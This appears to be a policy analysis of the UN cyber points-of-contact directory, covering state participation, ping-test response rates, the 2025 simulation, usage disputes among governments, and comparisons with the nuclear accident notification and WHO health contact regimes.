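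The language field may decide whom a caller tries first. During the negotiations, Bangladesh's Permanent Mission to the UN asked whether a contact's working language had to be a UN language. A technician who speaks only the national language can answer a test email with a dictionary, but would struggle to describe a failing network by telephone.

Some states want the website to do more. In July 2026 Cameroon proposed gradually adding secure communication and consultations among contacts, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The European Union supports moving the directory into a planned UN platform for cyber cooperation and training, CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports. Officials taking a course there might notice errors in their directory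 entries. But a site that also stored messages between rivals would be a much more attractive target than a list of telephone numbers. The EU had earlier cautioned against overloading the directory with new functions, Digital Watch reported.

### Who has joined

UNODA invited nominations in January 2024 and encouraged states to send them by 15 April, as Digital Watch's *UN OEWG Secretariat issues call for PoC nomination* describes. By the launch on 9 May, 92 states had done so, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The total has risen ever since, but more and more slowly:

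| Date | States in the directory | Share of the 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2024 | 92 | 48% |
| 4 December 2024 | 111 | 58% |
| 19 February 2025 | 116 | 60% |
| October 2025 | More than 120 | At least 62% |
| July 2026 | 125 | 65% |

Ambassador Gafoor, the OEWG's chair, announced the December figure at a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2024). The October figure comes from UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), and Russia gave the latest figure at the July 2026 plenary.

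Almost half the UN's members joined the directory in its first four months. Only nine more joined between February 2025 and July 2026. At that pace, the remaining 68 would take until early 2037 to join.

Outsiders cannot tell which states have not joined. When Gafoor announced that 111 states had joined, he asked UNODA in open session whether the list was on the website, then explained that it was password-protected. UNODA knows which states have not joined, but Gafoor did not want to "name and shame" anyone.

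UNIDIR's February 2025 explanation, a possible lack of awareness or capacity, fits what small states have since described. Vanuatu told the July 2026 plenary that often "the same handful of officials" run all its channels: the UN directory, a 24-hour network under the new UN cybercrime convention, links between response teams, and regional arrangements. Tuvalu was still laying the groundwork for a national response team, so it had no obvious office to name as a technical contact. Tonga, which has had a response team since 2016, was working to make its participation "complete and current".

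Lack of capacity cannot explain every delay in joining. The United Kingdom joined only in 2024, and Bosnia and Herzegovina had only just nominated its contacts when it spoke on 4 December, seven months after the launch. Both belong to the OSCE, and a government that already has a contact in a regional directory may need little more than a decision and an email to join the UN one. Political reluctance is harder to detect, because a government can stay out simply by not nominating anyone.

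The total of 125 states also does not measure how well each is represented. In December 2024, the 112 states then listed had 281 contacts, an average of 2.5 each. Russia complained in July 2026 that some listed states had named organisations or individuals with no authority to cooperate on incidents, instead of their national response teams, and that these contacts could not always be reached.

### The ping tests of 2024

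UNODA sent the first two ping tests on 10 June and 10 December 2024. In a February 2025 briefing transcribed by Digital Watch, UNODA said that each test was an email to all diplomatic and technical contacts, who had to confirm receipt within 48 hours. But Dominioni writes that the June email asked for a reply within 24 hours. If so, the first test was stricter, and the two results are not quite comparable.

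When a contact failed to reply, UNODA told that state's mission in New York by letter, so that the state could correct the entry. UNODA stressed that the letter was not a reprimand.

States knew the exact date of the first test well in advance. The chair's letter of 22 March, OEWG (2024), gave a programme for the launch meeting that listed a briefing on the test "scheduled for 10 June". Any ministry that read the programme had eleven weeks to warn its contacts. Gafoor announced only the month of the second test. He compared it to an unannounced school test, but also urged delegates to tell their capitals to get ready. The test email arrived six days later.

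The timing also made both tests easy. The first fell on a Monday and the second on a Tuesday, so the 48 hours ended before the weekend. UNODA apologised for holding the second so close to Christmas, but a test on Christmas Eve would have been more informative, because criminals often attack at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people are at work.

Pleil's figure for the two tests, a response rate of 60 to 70 per cent, could in principle count states or contacts. UNODA's results for December settle the matter:

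| What is counted | December 2024 result |
|---|---|
| Contacts who replied within 48 hours | 179 of 281 (64%) |
| Contacts who replied at all | 201 of 281 (72%) |
| States in which at least one contact replied | 92 of 112 (82%) |
| States in which every contact replied | 46 of 112 (41%) |

Only the first line falls within Pleil's range, so the range refers to individual contacts who replied in time. There appears to be no public figure for June alone. If the range is right, the June rate was at most about six percentage points higher than the December rate, or four points lower. Withholding the exact date therefore made little difference, at least when everybody knew the month.

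UNODA counted 179 replies in time, 22 late replies and 67 contacts who did not reply. These add up to 268, which leaves 13 contacts unaccounted for. Some emails may have bounced, the official may have misstated a figure, or the transcript may contain an error.

Some governments may have been silent because they had named only one contact. Nobody replied in 20 states, and in another 46 only some contacts replied. Each of these 66 states must have had at least one silent contact, and UNODA reported only 67 silent contacts in total. At least 19 of the 20 silent states must therefore have named just one contact. If the 13 unexplained contacts were also silent, that minimum falls to six.

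This reasoning assumes that UNODA counted late replies as replies when it sorted the states. If it did not, the numbers are consistent with every silent state having had two or more contacts. UNODA could easily check. If it did count late replies, asking the silent states for a second contact could improve the directory more than sending them further reminders.

### Two years without published results

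UNODA said in February 2025 that it would continue testing every six months but would no longer announce the exact dates. On that schedule, tests were due in June and December 2025 and in June 2026, and a sixth is due this month. At the July 2026 plenary, Russia thanked UNODA for regular tests, and Israel said, without giving a date, that it had taken part in "the ping test". UNODA does not appear to have published the date or result of any test after December 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the response rate has improved.

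Governments seem to know little more. At the same plenary, Russia proposed notifying states of the ping results to solve the problem of "dead contacts." The Dominican Republic also wanted the response figures shared, because they would show how far each state was carrying out its commitment. These requests suggest that the two states were not already receiving the results.

Their requests go further than an overall response rate. A government planning for an emergency needs to know which contacts reply, and UNODA could show this by adding the date of each contact's last successful test to the directory, so that a caller would know whom to try first. States might object that a rival could use the dates to find out whose contacts were inattentive, although the rival could learn much the same by emailing the contacts itself. Embarrassment is probably the bigger obstacle, and Gafoor promised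 delegates in 2024 that there would be no grades.

### The chance of reaching a given state

The nomination and ping figures together give a rough estimate of how useful the directory is to a caller. Suppose that a government needs to reach one of the UN's 193 members, chosen at random, and writes to a single contact there. Suppose also that contacts answer a real message as often as they answer a ping. With 120 states listed and 65 per cent of contacts answering, the chance that the state is listed and its contact answers within two days is

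(120 / 193) × 0.65 ≈ 0.40

With the 125 states of July 2026, it is 42 per cent.

Membership and response rate now limit the directory about equally, because the 125 participating states are 65 per cent of the UN's 193 members and the response rate is also 65 per cent. The chance of getting an answer would rise to 65 per cent if every remaining state joined and contacts answered no more often, or if no other state joined but every listed contact answered.

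With two contacts who fail independently, the chance of at least one answer from a listed state rises to 1 − 0.35², or 88 per cent. But if a public holiday, a network failure or a minister's order silences both at once, the chance stays near 65 per cent. Between these extremes it is

1 − 0.35² − ρ × 0.35 × 0.65

where ρ, the correlation between the two contacts, runs from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always fail together.

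In December 2024, at least one contact replied in 82 per cent of the listed states. If every state had named exactly two contacts, ρ would be about 0.25, which suggests that most failures were separate. This estimate is rough because the average state had 2.5 contacts, some probably had one, and the 82 per cent may include late replies. Based on the 82 per cent figure, a caller who writes to every listed contact has about a 53 per cent chance of reaching a randomly chosen UN member.

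Both governments may need to be in the directory, since it is meant for participating states. If membership were spread at random, both states would be listed in only about 42 per cent of possible pairs.

Germany, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom all take part, and a dispute is more likely to involve states like these than a small island. But attackers can hijack servers anywhere, and poorly protected servers are probably more common in countries with few specialists, which are also the countries most likely to be missing from the directory.

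The larger weakness in the estimate is the two-day limit. UNODA has not published how quickly contacts replied, so there is no way to calculate the chance of an answer within an hour. In the OSCE's first communication check, half of the states that answered took more than 14 hours. If UN contacts are about as fast, someone who writes to one contact in a random state has roughly a one in five chance of an answer within 14 hours. A telephone call would presumably have a better chance, but the ping tests do not cover telephones.

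### The simulation of March 2025

Gafoor convened the first exercise for the contacts in March 2025, and UNODA ran it with UNIDIR and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. It was meant to familiarize contacts with the directory and clarify the roles of diplomats and technicians, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*.

The three-hour simulation took place online, in a format UNODA explained in its February briefing. Each state could send up to two contacts, who took part as either diplomats or technicians. A contact who held both jobs had to choose one. Participants worked on a fictional cyber incident by contacting each other and exchanging information. States that had not yet nominated anyone could also take part, which gave hesitant governments a chance to see what the job involved.

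The organisers ran the simulation four times, on 10, 11, 17 and 18 March, to accommodate different time zones. Two sessions were for the Americas, Europe and Africa, and two were for Asia and the Pacific. This spared officials from working at night, but it also removed one of the main difficulties of a global directory, which is reaching contacts in distant time zones. A contact in Berlin could practise with one in Brasília, but probably not with one in Tokyo, where the working day ends at about the time Berlin's begins. The UN exercise was the natural place to practise across such gaps, because the regional directories offer little opportunity to do so.

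The simulation was also held only in English. UNODA apologised for this, citing logistical and financial constraints. Contacts who work in French, Spanish or Arabic either practised in a foreign language or stayed away. At the July 2026 plenary, the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined other states in calling for more multilingual work, but the call was not specifically about the simulation.

Participants had to register by 25 February, so they knew the date at least 13 days ahead and had set the time aside. The exercise could therefore test whether contacts understood a request, but hardly whether anyone would have been available to receive an unannounced one.

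The organisers do not appear to have published the scenario, the number of participants or what they learned. UNODA had expected "many lessons learned". Other states could use such lessons, for instance how often a diplomat received a question meant for a technician, or how many participants could find the right entry without help. In its final report in July 2025, the OEWG called for regular simulations and ping tests, as Dominioni records. A year later Côte d'Ivoire was still recommending regular simulations, and wanted them to include national response teams as well as the listed contacts.

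### A template that states have not agreed

UNODA also produced a standard message in March 2025, but states have yet to adopt it. They had asked in July 2024 for an example by April 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG’s eighth substantive session*. Dominioni lists agreement on a voluntary template among the questions left to the Global Mechanism. Russia told the July 2026 plenary that states had run out of time to discuss the draft properly while negotiating the OEWG's final report.

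At that plenary, Thailand found the example useful but suggested adding urgency and confidentiality, so the example presumably has no adequate field for either. These omissions are odd. Callers are already asked to indicate urgency under the inquiry procedure that states agreed in 2023, and a recipient needs to know whether it may forward a message before sending it to a power company.

Russia thought the draft could serve as a basis for messages between diplomats, but said that technicians need precise technical data, and offered its own drafts. The distinction is fair, since a diplomat may need only a paragraph on what happened and what the sender wants, while a technician cannot look for a hijacked server without its address and the times of the traffic. Côte d'Ivoire wanted templates that stay quick and simple in an emergency.

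A short form for the first message, with a technical annex that the sender fills in when the data is ready, could meet both wishes. The OSCE wrote nine templates for different purposes. The UN has far more members and has reached no agreement after more than a year, so it would probably do better to adopt one imperfect form and revise it after the next simulation.

### What a ping, a simulation and a real call each show

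Some contacts who answer every ping could still miss an urgent message from another state, partly because the sender would be different. UNODA always writes from the same address and has asked contacts to save it so that the test does not go to junk mail. A foreign official who writes during an incident will use an address that the contact may never have seen. The message might well mention malware and ask for a quick response, much like the fraudulent emails that ministries train their staff to ignore.

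UNODA could test this by asking a few volunteer states to send the pings in its place, from their ordinary government addresses. It would also learn whether contacts check that a stranger's message is genuine before they reply.

| | Ping test | Simulation of March 2025 | Real call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the listed email address work? | Yes, if the contact replies | Not tested, since participants registered in advance | Yes, if the caller uses it |
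| Will the contact notice an unexpected message from a stranger? | Not tested, since UNODA is a known sender | Not tested | Yes |
| Does the contact understand the request? | Not tested | Tested, in English | Yes |
| Can the contact get a decision from superiors? | Not tested | Probably not tested | Yes, if the matter needs one |
| Will the government share information with a rival? | Not tested | Not tested, since the incident was fictional | For that rival and that incident only |

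The last line matters most for preventing conflict, and no exercise can settle it. In a simulation, a technician can hand over invented server logs without approval because they reveal nothing about the country's real networks. Argentina said in July 2026 that the directory's success depends on whether states trust it enough to use it, as well as on periodic tests.

Real calls are more informative but hard to generalise from. A quick reply from a friendly neighbour during working hours is little evidence that a hostile government would reply on a weekend night. If no reply comes, the caller cannot tell whether the address has stopped working or the other state has chosen not to answer. A recent successful ping would make a technical fault less likely, which is another reason for UNODA to share the ping results.

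The Dominican Republic, which had recently chaired the OAS working group on confidence-building measures (CBMs), told the July 2026 plenary that a contact named on paper may not be able to respond at any hour of the year. It said direct technical cooperation between states had been key after a ransomware attack on public services in its region. In its view, CBMs had made that cooperation easier by building trust beforehand, but they were not necessarily tools for responding in real time.

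Tonga had a similar experience when attackers hit its health system in 2025, after the UN directory had opened. Tonga said its established relationships with partners brought rapid help and led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. It called the directory the OEWG's flagship practical achievement, but did not mention using it during the attack.

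## The dispute over how states should use the UN directory

The rules that states agreed on in 2023 do not limit how many messages a government may send to another's contacts, and they leave replies to each recipient's discretion. Governments disagreed about both points within seven months of the directory's launch in May 2024. France warned others not to overuse it, while China, echoing Russia, wanted contacts to respond more often.

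### What France and Germany complained about

France told the OEWG on 5 December 2024 that its contact had received several messages from other states and had answered them, according to a Digital Watch transcript. One concerned an IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) that was no longer active when the request was sent. Attackers can change addresses within hours, so such requests quickly become less useful.

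The French delegate then repeated an earlier call not to "exploit" or "overuse" the directory, since that could make it inoperable. The quoted words are an interpreter's, and "exploit" may translate a French term closer to "use for political ends." Several messages in seven months are not many, so France was probably worried less about its workload than about the purpose of some requests or the habits other states might form.

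Germany described a clearer case at the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it recalled a complaint it had made in 2025 about "repetitive, identical messages from a certain state". Germany's cybersecurity agency, its technical contact, had confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority that could deal with the content. The sender ignored these replies and kept repeating the request. Germany concluded that this was not a responsible or sincere use of the directory.

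Germany did not say what the messages were about or how many there were, so it is unclear whether they were only a nuisance or frequent enough to make staff miss a real emergency. Repetition alone does not prove bad faith, since a response team's software may send a new notice whenever it detects hostile traffic from the same address. But a sender that learns which office can help and never acts on that information does not seem very interested in an answer.

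### How Russia describes its requests

Russia had also asked states to use the directory in good faith. In March 2024, two months before the launch, *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova* urged states to use it to reduce tensions and develop "depoliticized" cooperation. Tyazhlova named the foreign ministry as Russia's diplomatic contact and the national computer incident centre as its technical one. She also suggested that the directory could become the basis for consultations about activities that worry a state, a much broader use than exchanging IP addresses.

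In July 2026 Russia told the plenary that certain capitals "simply ignore our requests for political reasons", and that these same countries accused others of cyberattacks without evidence. It sees the directory as an alternative to such accusations because specialists can use it to trace the source of an attack together. Like Germany, Russia gave no figures for how many requests it had sent or how many went unanswered, and it did not name the governments that had ignored them.

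Russia also did not explain how it knew the reasons were political. In the same speech, it complained about contacts who lacked authority or could not be reached, which could also explain the silence.

In December 2024, China partly agreed with both sides. It supported Russia's call for fuller use of the directory and higher response rates, but it also said that each state may decide what kinds of information its contacts receive and answer, and that technical requests should be factual and backed by evidence. A government could cite either of these conditions to justify ignoring a Russian request.

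### Whose requests were they?

Neither France nor Germany named a sender. In Germany's case, circumstantial evidence points to Russia. Russia says governments that accuse others ignore its requests, and Germany has publicly accused Russia on behalf of dozens of states. Germany also spoke shortly after Russia at the same July meeting, although it had probably prepared its statement beforehand. The evidence is much weaker in France's case, because France referred to several "international partners" and said it had answered them.

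If Russia was the sender, the two accounts may describe the same exchange. For example, Russia's technical contact might ask Germany to investigate a server, and the German agency might reply that another authority has to handle the matter. Germany would then consider the request answered, while Russia, having learned nothing about the server, would consider it ignored. Russia's complaint may also concern other countries that sent no reply.

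A short, standard status message would remove some of this ambiguity. The recipient could say that it had received the request, had passed it to a named office, or had closed the case and would not reply further. Germany's agency did roughly the first two. Saying that the case was closed might not have satisfied the sender, but it would have made it harder to claim that nobody had answered. Each request could also carry a reference number, and a sender who repeated a request would have to state what had changed.

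A government accused of a cyberattack can also use silence politically, by asking its accuser for evidence and then presenting the lack of a reply as proof that the accuser has none. Russia came close to making this argument in July. But an accuser may have evidence and still not reply, because an answer could reveal how it detected the attack. It may also suspect that the request is an attempt to find out what it knows.

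### The burden on small administrations

Several Pacific states discussed the volume of messages in July 2026. Speaking for 15 members of the Pacific Islands Forum, Tonga asked for a shared understanding that states would use the directory proportionately and with regard for the limited capacity of smaller countries. According to the United Nations transcript, Kiribati said that every message takes up the time of the small team that defends its networks. In Nauru, the same people often handle cyber security, diplomacy and digital policy.

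These transcripts are machine-made and can contain errors; this one repeatedly has "NATO" in place of "Nauru". But it closely matches the official text of the European Union's speech, published by the EEAS, so it is probably reliable on the gist of the debate, though not on every word.

Nauru had not yet registered a contact, and Kiribati was still completing its participation, so their concern was probably about what might happen once they were listed. This concern matters for recruitment because a government with three suitable officials may stay out of the directory if it expects larger states to treat those officials as a help desk.

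Australia, a member of the same forum, went further than the joint statement. It warned against using the directory to overwhelm contacts or create "unreasonable expectations of response", and insisted that states remain free to choose other channels. South Korea also warned against misuse, but neither country accused a particular state. Australia's warning protects small states, but it also suits larger governments that would rather not answer certain requests, though a ministry with hundreds of cyber specialists cannot credibly claim to lack the staff.

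### Several channels, the same few officials

Vanuatu's main worry was how many channels its few officials have to run at once. One of these is the 24/7 network under the UN Convention against Cybercrime. That treaty requires each party to name a contact who is available at all hours to help with criminal investigations and electronic evidence, whereas the directory is voluntary.

The channels have different purposes, at least on paper:

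| Channel | Who usually answers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Links between response teams | Technicians | Sharing technical data and stopping an attack |
| Police cooperation, including the convention's 24/7 network | Police or prosecutors | Investigating a crime and preserving evidence |
| Regional directories | Diplomats, technicians or both | Handling incidents between states in one region |
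| UN directory | Diplomats, technicians or both | Handling incidents between states anywhere |
| Embassies and foreign ministries | Diplomats | Protests and wider security concerns |

A single incident can fit every row. If ransomware shuts down a hospital and the traffic comes from a server abroad, the victim's technicians want the server disconnected, the police want its contents preserved, and the foreign ministry wants to know whether a government was involved. These aims can conflict, because disconnecting the server carelessly may destroy evidence. In a large country, three offices receive the three requests and have to coordinate, while in a small one the same person may receive all three, possibly without realising they concern the same server.

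Vanuatu asked for guidance on what each channel is for, and for states to name the same contacts across channels where their national structures allow it. Using the same contacts reduces the risk that two offices give different answers, but one person's illness can then leave every channel unanswered. A state making contact could avoid much of the confusion by listing in each message the other channels it has already tried.

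The African Union wanted regional contacts integrated with the global directory, which could spare officials from updating two lists. The Netherlands is more cautious about overlap. It values the directory for creating lines of contact where they were "unavailable or unclear", and does not want it to replace networks that already work. The EU likewise calls it a voluntary tool for cases where other means are lacking.

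### Does this leave rivals without a channel?

The EU's position, read literally, should favour use of the directory between rivals. States that cooperate closely can call people they already know, while hostile states are more likely to lack a working channel. The difficulty is deciding when other means are lacking. Germany and Russia, for example, both belong to the OSCE and can exchange diplomatic notes, so either could say that another channel exists, even if nobody at the other end is willing to discuss an incident.

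Germany's list of alternatives includes police cooperation, regional contacts and FIRST, the global forum of response teams. FIRST told the July plenary that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries, slightly fewer than the 125 states in the directory. Its members include companies and universities, so a country can be counted among the 118 even if its national response team is not a member. For governments outside such networks, the directory may offer the only obvious technical contact.

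The United Kingdom added another limit, saying that a state may find the directory inappropriate when malicious activity is clearly part of a deliberate, state-sponsored campaign. This is reasonable, since a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to help investigate it. But together, the UK and EU positions would limit the directory mainly to ambiguous incidents between states that lack a better way to contact each other.

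The risk is that a government deceived by a false flag becomes certain too early and sees no reason to ask. A government that is fairly sure but has not yet taken a public position could still send a brief question without disclosing its best evidence.

States that use the directory only when everything else has failed will also get little practice with it. Argentina considers confidence as necessary as ping tests, and states are unlikely to build that confidence this way. Rivals could start with matters that embarrass neither side, such as a warning about criminals who are attacking both.

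### Can a voluntary channel carry an accusation?

Under the agreed text, a notice implies no blame and requires no answer. A government that wants to put an accusation on record or demand an explanation therefore has better reason to use its ambassador or a public statement. The UK told the plenary that the directory does not alter a state's right to attribute an attack.

Pakistan has asked states not to use the directory to determine the technical or political attribution of incidents. The political restriction is easy to support, but the technical one would make the directory much less useful. When one response team asks another who was renting a server on a certain night, it is already doing part of the attribution. If contacts could not discuss such facts, they could do little to stop a mistaken accusation.

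In July, Côte d'Ivoire proposed a more workable order, in which states consult, exchange information and rigorously establish the facts, and avoid premature accusations. The directory suits the early steps, when a government still needs information about the incident. But the government cannot be required to wait for an answer before accusing anyone, because an attacker could then delay every accusation by promising to investigate.

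Russia sees the directory as an alternative to political attribution, but joint technical work can prevent false accusations only if both governments want the truth to come out. The victim of a guilty state needs some other way to respond. Russia is right, however, that governments which refuse to discuss evidence make their accusations harder for outsiders to assess.

### Would a deadline for replies help?

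Australia's warning about expectations suggests that a deadline would meet strong resistance, and not only from Western states. Cuba said in July that confidence-building measures must remain voluntary, and China had defended each state's freedom to choose what it answers. Germany does not want such measures to enter "the field of expectations, or even obligations".

The burden depends on what a contact has to do before the deadline. For illustration, if each of the other 124 listed states sent one request a month and each request took an hour to answer properly, a contact would spend 124 hours a month answering them, or about three working weeks. Acknowledging them at five minutes each would take about ten hours.

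A deadline for full answers could therefore drive small states away or lead them to send empty replies. A deadline for acknowledgement alone would avoid this. It would also serve Vanuatu's interests, even though Vanuatu speaks for overstretched administrations. Its delegate said of the channels that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". An official who knows that only a short acknowledgement is due by morning can plan for it.

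Such a rule would need to limit repeated requests, because otherwise a hostile state could send hundreds of messages and complain about every missed acknowledgement. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because UNODA does not see the messages and a state can ignore the deadline without leaving the directory. The main benefit would be that, if most contacts acknowledged urgent messages within a few hours, a caller who heard nothing would know sooner to telephone, try an embassy or ask a third country to help.

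Germany's agency sent an acknowledgement but the messages continued, so an acknowledgement does not necessarily end a dispute. Singapore prefers to let states use the directory flexibly before they develop more standards and procedures. This avoids bad rules, but leaves the officials who receive the messages to handle the current dispute.

### What the thematic groups have before them

The Global Mechanism has two thematic groups, one for specific challenges in cyber security and one for capacity building. They are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so as of 5 December they have no outcome to report.

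EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains that the groups are informal and lack the authority to settle anything. They report to the plenary, where consensus gives every state an effective veto. States have also disagreed about who should help run the groups. A meeting earlier in 2026 ended without agreement on this, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, and delegations disagreed about it again in July.

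Russia has the most ambitious plans for the directory. It wants states to finish the message template, bring the contacts together in person, and either give the directory its own item in the programme of work or set up an ad hoc group for it. It also wants these discussions to start immediately, with all states taking part and deciding by consensus. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association, reports that Russia announced a plan for cyber exercises under UN auspices. Russia told the plenary that contacts could use these exercises to practise working together.

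A separate group would give technicians time to discuss details that diplomats tend to skip. It would also give Russia a regular place to complain about unanswered requests, which may make Western governments reluctant to agree, although they could use it to complain about repeated requests. An in-person meeting seems easier to accept. Peru, which has no obvious stake in the dispute, suggested in December 2024 that at least the diplomatic contacts should meet in New York.

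Other proposals concern how to use existing measures and contacts. Argentina wants the group on specific challenges to develop practical guidance on confidence-building measures, and the group on capacity building to help strengthen national contacts. The Confidence Builders promised a working paper before the December session comparing how regional organisations carry out these measures. Canada supported a second simulation for the contacts in the autumn. Iran wants the group on specific challenges to consider two further measures, one on access to security products and one on shared technical terms.

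The Pacific request for proportionate use and the Russian request for a template are easier to reconcile than the July speeches suggest. A template could have fields for whether the sender has raised the matter before, which other channels it has used, and what has changed since its last message. It could also include boxes for the recipient to tick, marked "received" and "passed to another authority". Small states would get fewer duplicate requests and Russia would get clearer replies, without either side having to accept the other's account of who has been acting in bad faith.

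## Contact points that must answer at any hour: nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and the US–Russia cyber link

Governments that resist deadlines for cyber messages have accepted stricter rules in other fields. Two binding agreements require them to keep a contact available at all hours, one for nuclear accidents and the other for disease outbreaks. The agreement on outbreaks also sets deadlines in hours. In 2013 the United States and Russia arranged to send cyber messages through duty desks that both already staffed day and night for nuclear arms control. All three systems have run long enough to show which problems a permanent desk solves.

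### The duty to report a nuclear accident

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and Sweden learned of the release from its own radiation detectors two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It covers accidents that could send enough radioactive material across a border to matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety.

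The Convention requires states to give notice of an accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. Article 6 comes closer to a duty to answer, because the notifying state must respond promptly when an affected state asks for further information. But it only has to do so "as far as is reasonably practicable", which leaves a government in the middle of an accident a lot of discretion. Article 7 is firmer, requiring every party to name its competent authorities and a point of contact that is continuously available. The IAEA must also keep a focal point continuously available.

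The threshold for notification gives governments more room to delay than the wording on speed does. Somebody has to judge whether a release could matter to another country, and in the first hours only the state with the damaged plant has the measurements. An official who hopes the leak will stay small can put off notifying anyone without openly breaking the rule.

OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations. After forty years, that is only slightly more states than the 125 that joined the voluntary UN cyber directory in about two years. A binding duty has evidently not deterred many governments, although most governments have no reactor and so expect to receive warnings more often than send them.

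The IAEA divides the work between national warning points and competent authorities. A warning point is staffed at all hours to receive alerts and pass them on. A competent authority, often the nuclear regulator, verifies the information and can speak for the state. A country therefore needs only a duty officer at night who knows which senior nuclear expert to call. The cyber directories instead divide contacts into diplomats and technicians, and each government decides whether to staff either role at night.

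Both offices use the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a protected website where authorities post reports and the IAEA circulates alerts. The contact details are in a manual that the IAEA keeps from the public, partly so that the channels "remain exclusively for use in an emergency response". Russia, by contrast, wants the UN cyber directory to be in everyday use. The IAEA's rule spares contacts routine traffic, but many of them rarely handle a message as a result, so the agency has to make up for the lack of practice with exercises.

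### How often nuclear contacts confirm a test

The exercises, called ConvEx (short for Convention Exercise), have three levels. Level 1 tests the communication channels. Level 2 rehearses particular tasks, such as asking other states for help. In level 3, the IAEA simulates a full-scale emergency every three to five years.

| Exercise | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1a | February 2024 | 119 contact points |
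| ConvEx-1b | August 2024 | 123 contact points |
| ConvEx-2b, held three times | March, July and September 2024 | 35, 22 and 35 states |
| ConvEx-2c, hosted by Pakistan | October 2024 | 47 states |
| ConvEx-2e, held 11 times | During 2024 | 9 states |
| ConvEx-3, hosted by Romania | June 2025 | More than 75 countries |

The figures for 2024 come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). They count participants, not response rates. The review calls participation high for most of the exercises, but it also reports that only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, through USIE and other channels such as email and fax. The share was 49 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in 2023, according to the IAEA's previous review.

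The two statements are compatible if the 119 and 123 contact points that "participated" at level 1 were the ones that confirmed. The IAEA would then have written to roughly 290 contact points each time, and well over half would not have confirmed.

This is a poor result for contacts that a treaty requires to be available continuously. In the UN's ping test of December 2024, 64 per cent of contacts replied within 48 hours, although no treaty required them to. The comparison is rough, since the IAEA's review does not give a time limit or break the percentage down by exercise, and logging in to a website to confirm a message takes more effort than answering an email. Still, the figures do not suggest that a legal duty by itself makes contacts answer tests.

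Part of the explanation may be that many warning points are in countries without a nuclear plant. In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved or might have involved nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, about one every two days, which keeps its own staff in practice. A duty officer in a country with no reactors could serve a whole posting without seeing an alert that mattered to that country, and may treat a test as another automatic notice.

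States put more effort into the large exercises. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes one in June 2025 that simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant and lasted 36 hours. An exercise that long requires at least one change of shift, and the officials coming on duty have to take over unfinished exchanges. The UN's simulation for cyber contacts, by contrast, lasted three hours. The plan for the Romanian exercise also called for a regional response involving Bulgaria and Moldova and added cyber security to the scenario.

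The IAEA shares its exercise schedules with states in advance to encourage them to take part. As with the first UN pings, this notice makes contacts easier to reach, so the figure for an unannounced alert could be below 42 per cent. It could also be higher, because a real alert would presumably come with telephone calls and news reports.

### Deadlines for reporting an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind almost every country. Each must name a National Focal Point that WHO can reach at all times. The focal point is an office, usually in the health ministry or a public health institute. It sends urgent reports to WHO, collects information from other parts of the government and passes WHO's advice back to them.

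Under the Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event once it reaches the national level. If the event may be an international emergency, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO may therefore be notified as late as 72 hours after the report reaches the national level, plus any time the report spent in district and provincial offices.

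If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source before the government notifies it, it can ask the government to verify the report. The government then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and send what it knows. WHO's *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy*, a benchmark for national officials, sets a goal of answering WHO's messages within 24 to 48 hours in general, and within 24 hours for a possible international emergency.

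In 2017 WHO held round-the-clock contact details for 98 per cent of national focal points, according to its *National IHR Focal Points*, although about 20 per cent of the staff mainly responsible changed each year. Such turnover figures are rarely published. At that rate, if a secretariat corrected a list of named individuals once a year, about 10 per cent of entries would be out of date on average, compared with 15 per cent if postings lasted three years. Turnover affects focal points less because they are offices.

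WHO's Western Pacific office has run an exercise every year since 2008, except 2009, to test whether the contact details work. The exercise uses an invented emergency, most often a respiratory virus. In 2024, 35 of the region's 37 countries and areas took part.

| What participants did | Average, 2008–2024 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could be reached by email | 99% | 100% |
| Could be reached by telephone | 64% | 60% |
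| Notified WHO of the event | 80% | 57% |
| Consulted other agencies in their own country | 73% | 66% |

Telephone calls worked much worse than emails in these exercises. Results for calls have not improved, ranging from 29 per cent in 2016 to 87 per cent a year later. Staff can answer an email when they return to their desks, but they have to be there to take a call. If cyber contacts behave like these health offices, the response rates to the UN's email pings overstate how many would answer a telephone call.

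The results may also overstate the region's performance. They cover only the governments that chose to take part, and callers could use alternative contact details if a focal point had supplied them. Counting the two governments that did not take part in 2024 as failures would lower the telephone figure from 60 to 57 per cent.

In 2024 all 35 participants could be reached by email, but only 20 notified WHO of the simulated outbreak, which involved an unfamiliar virus spread by insects. Perhaps some officials were unsure whether they needed to report it.

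### Offices without enough authority

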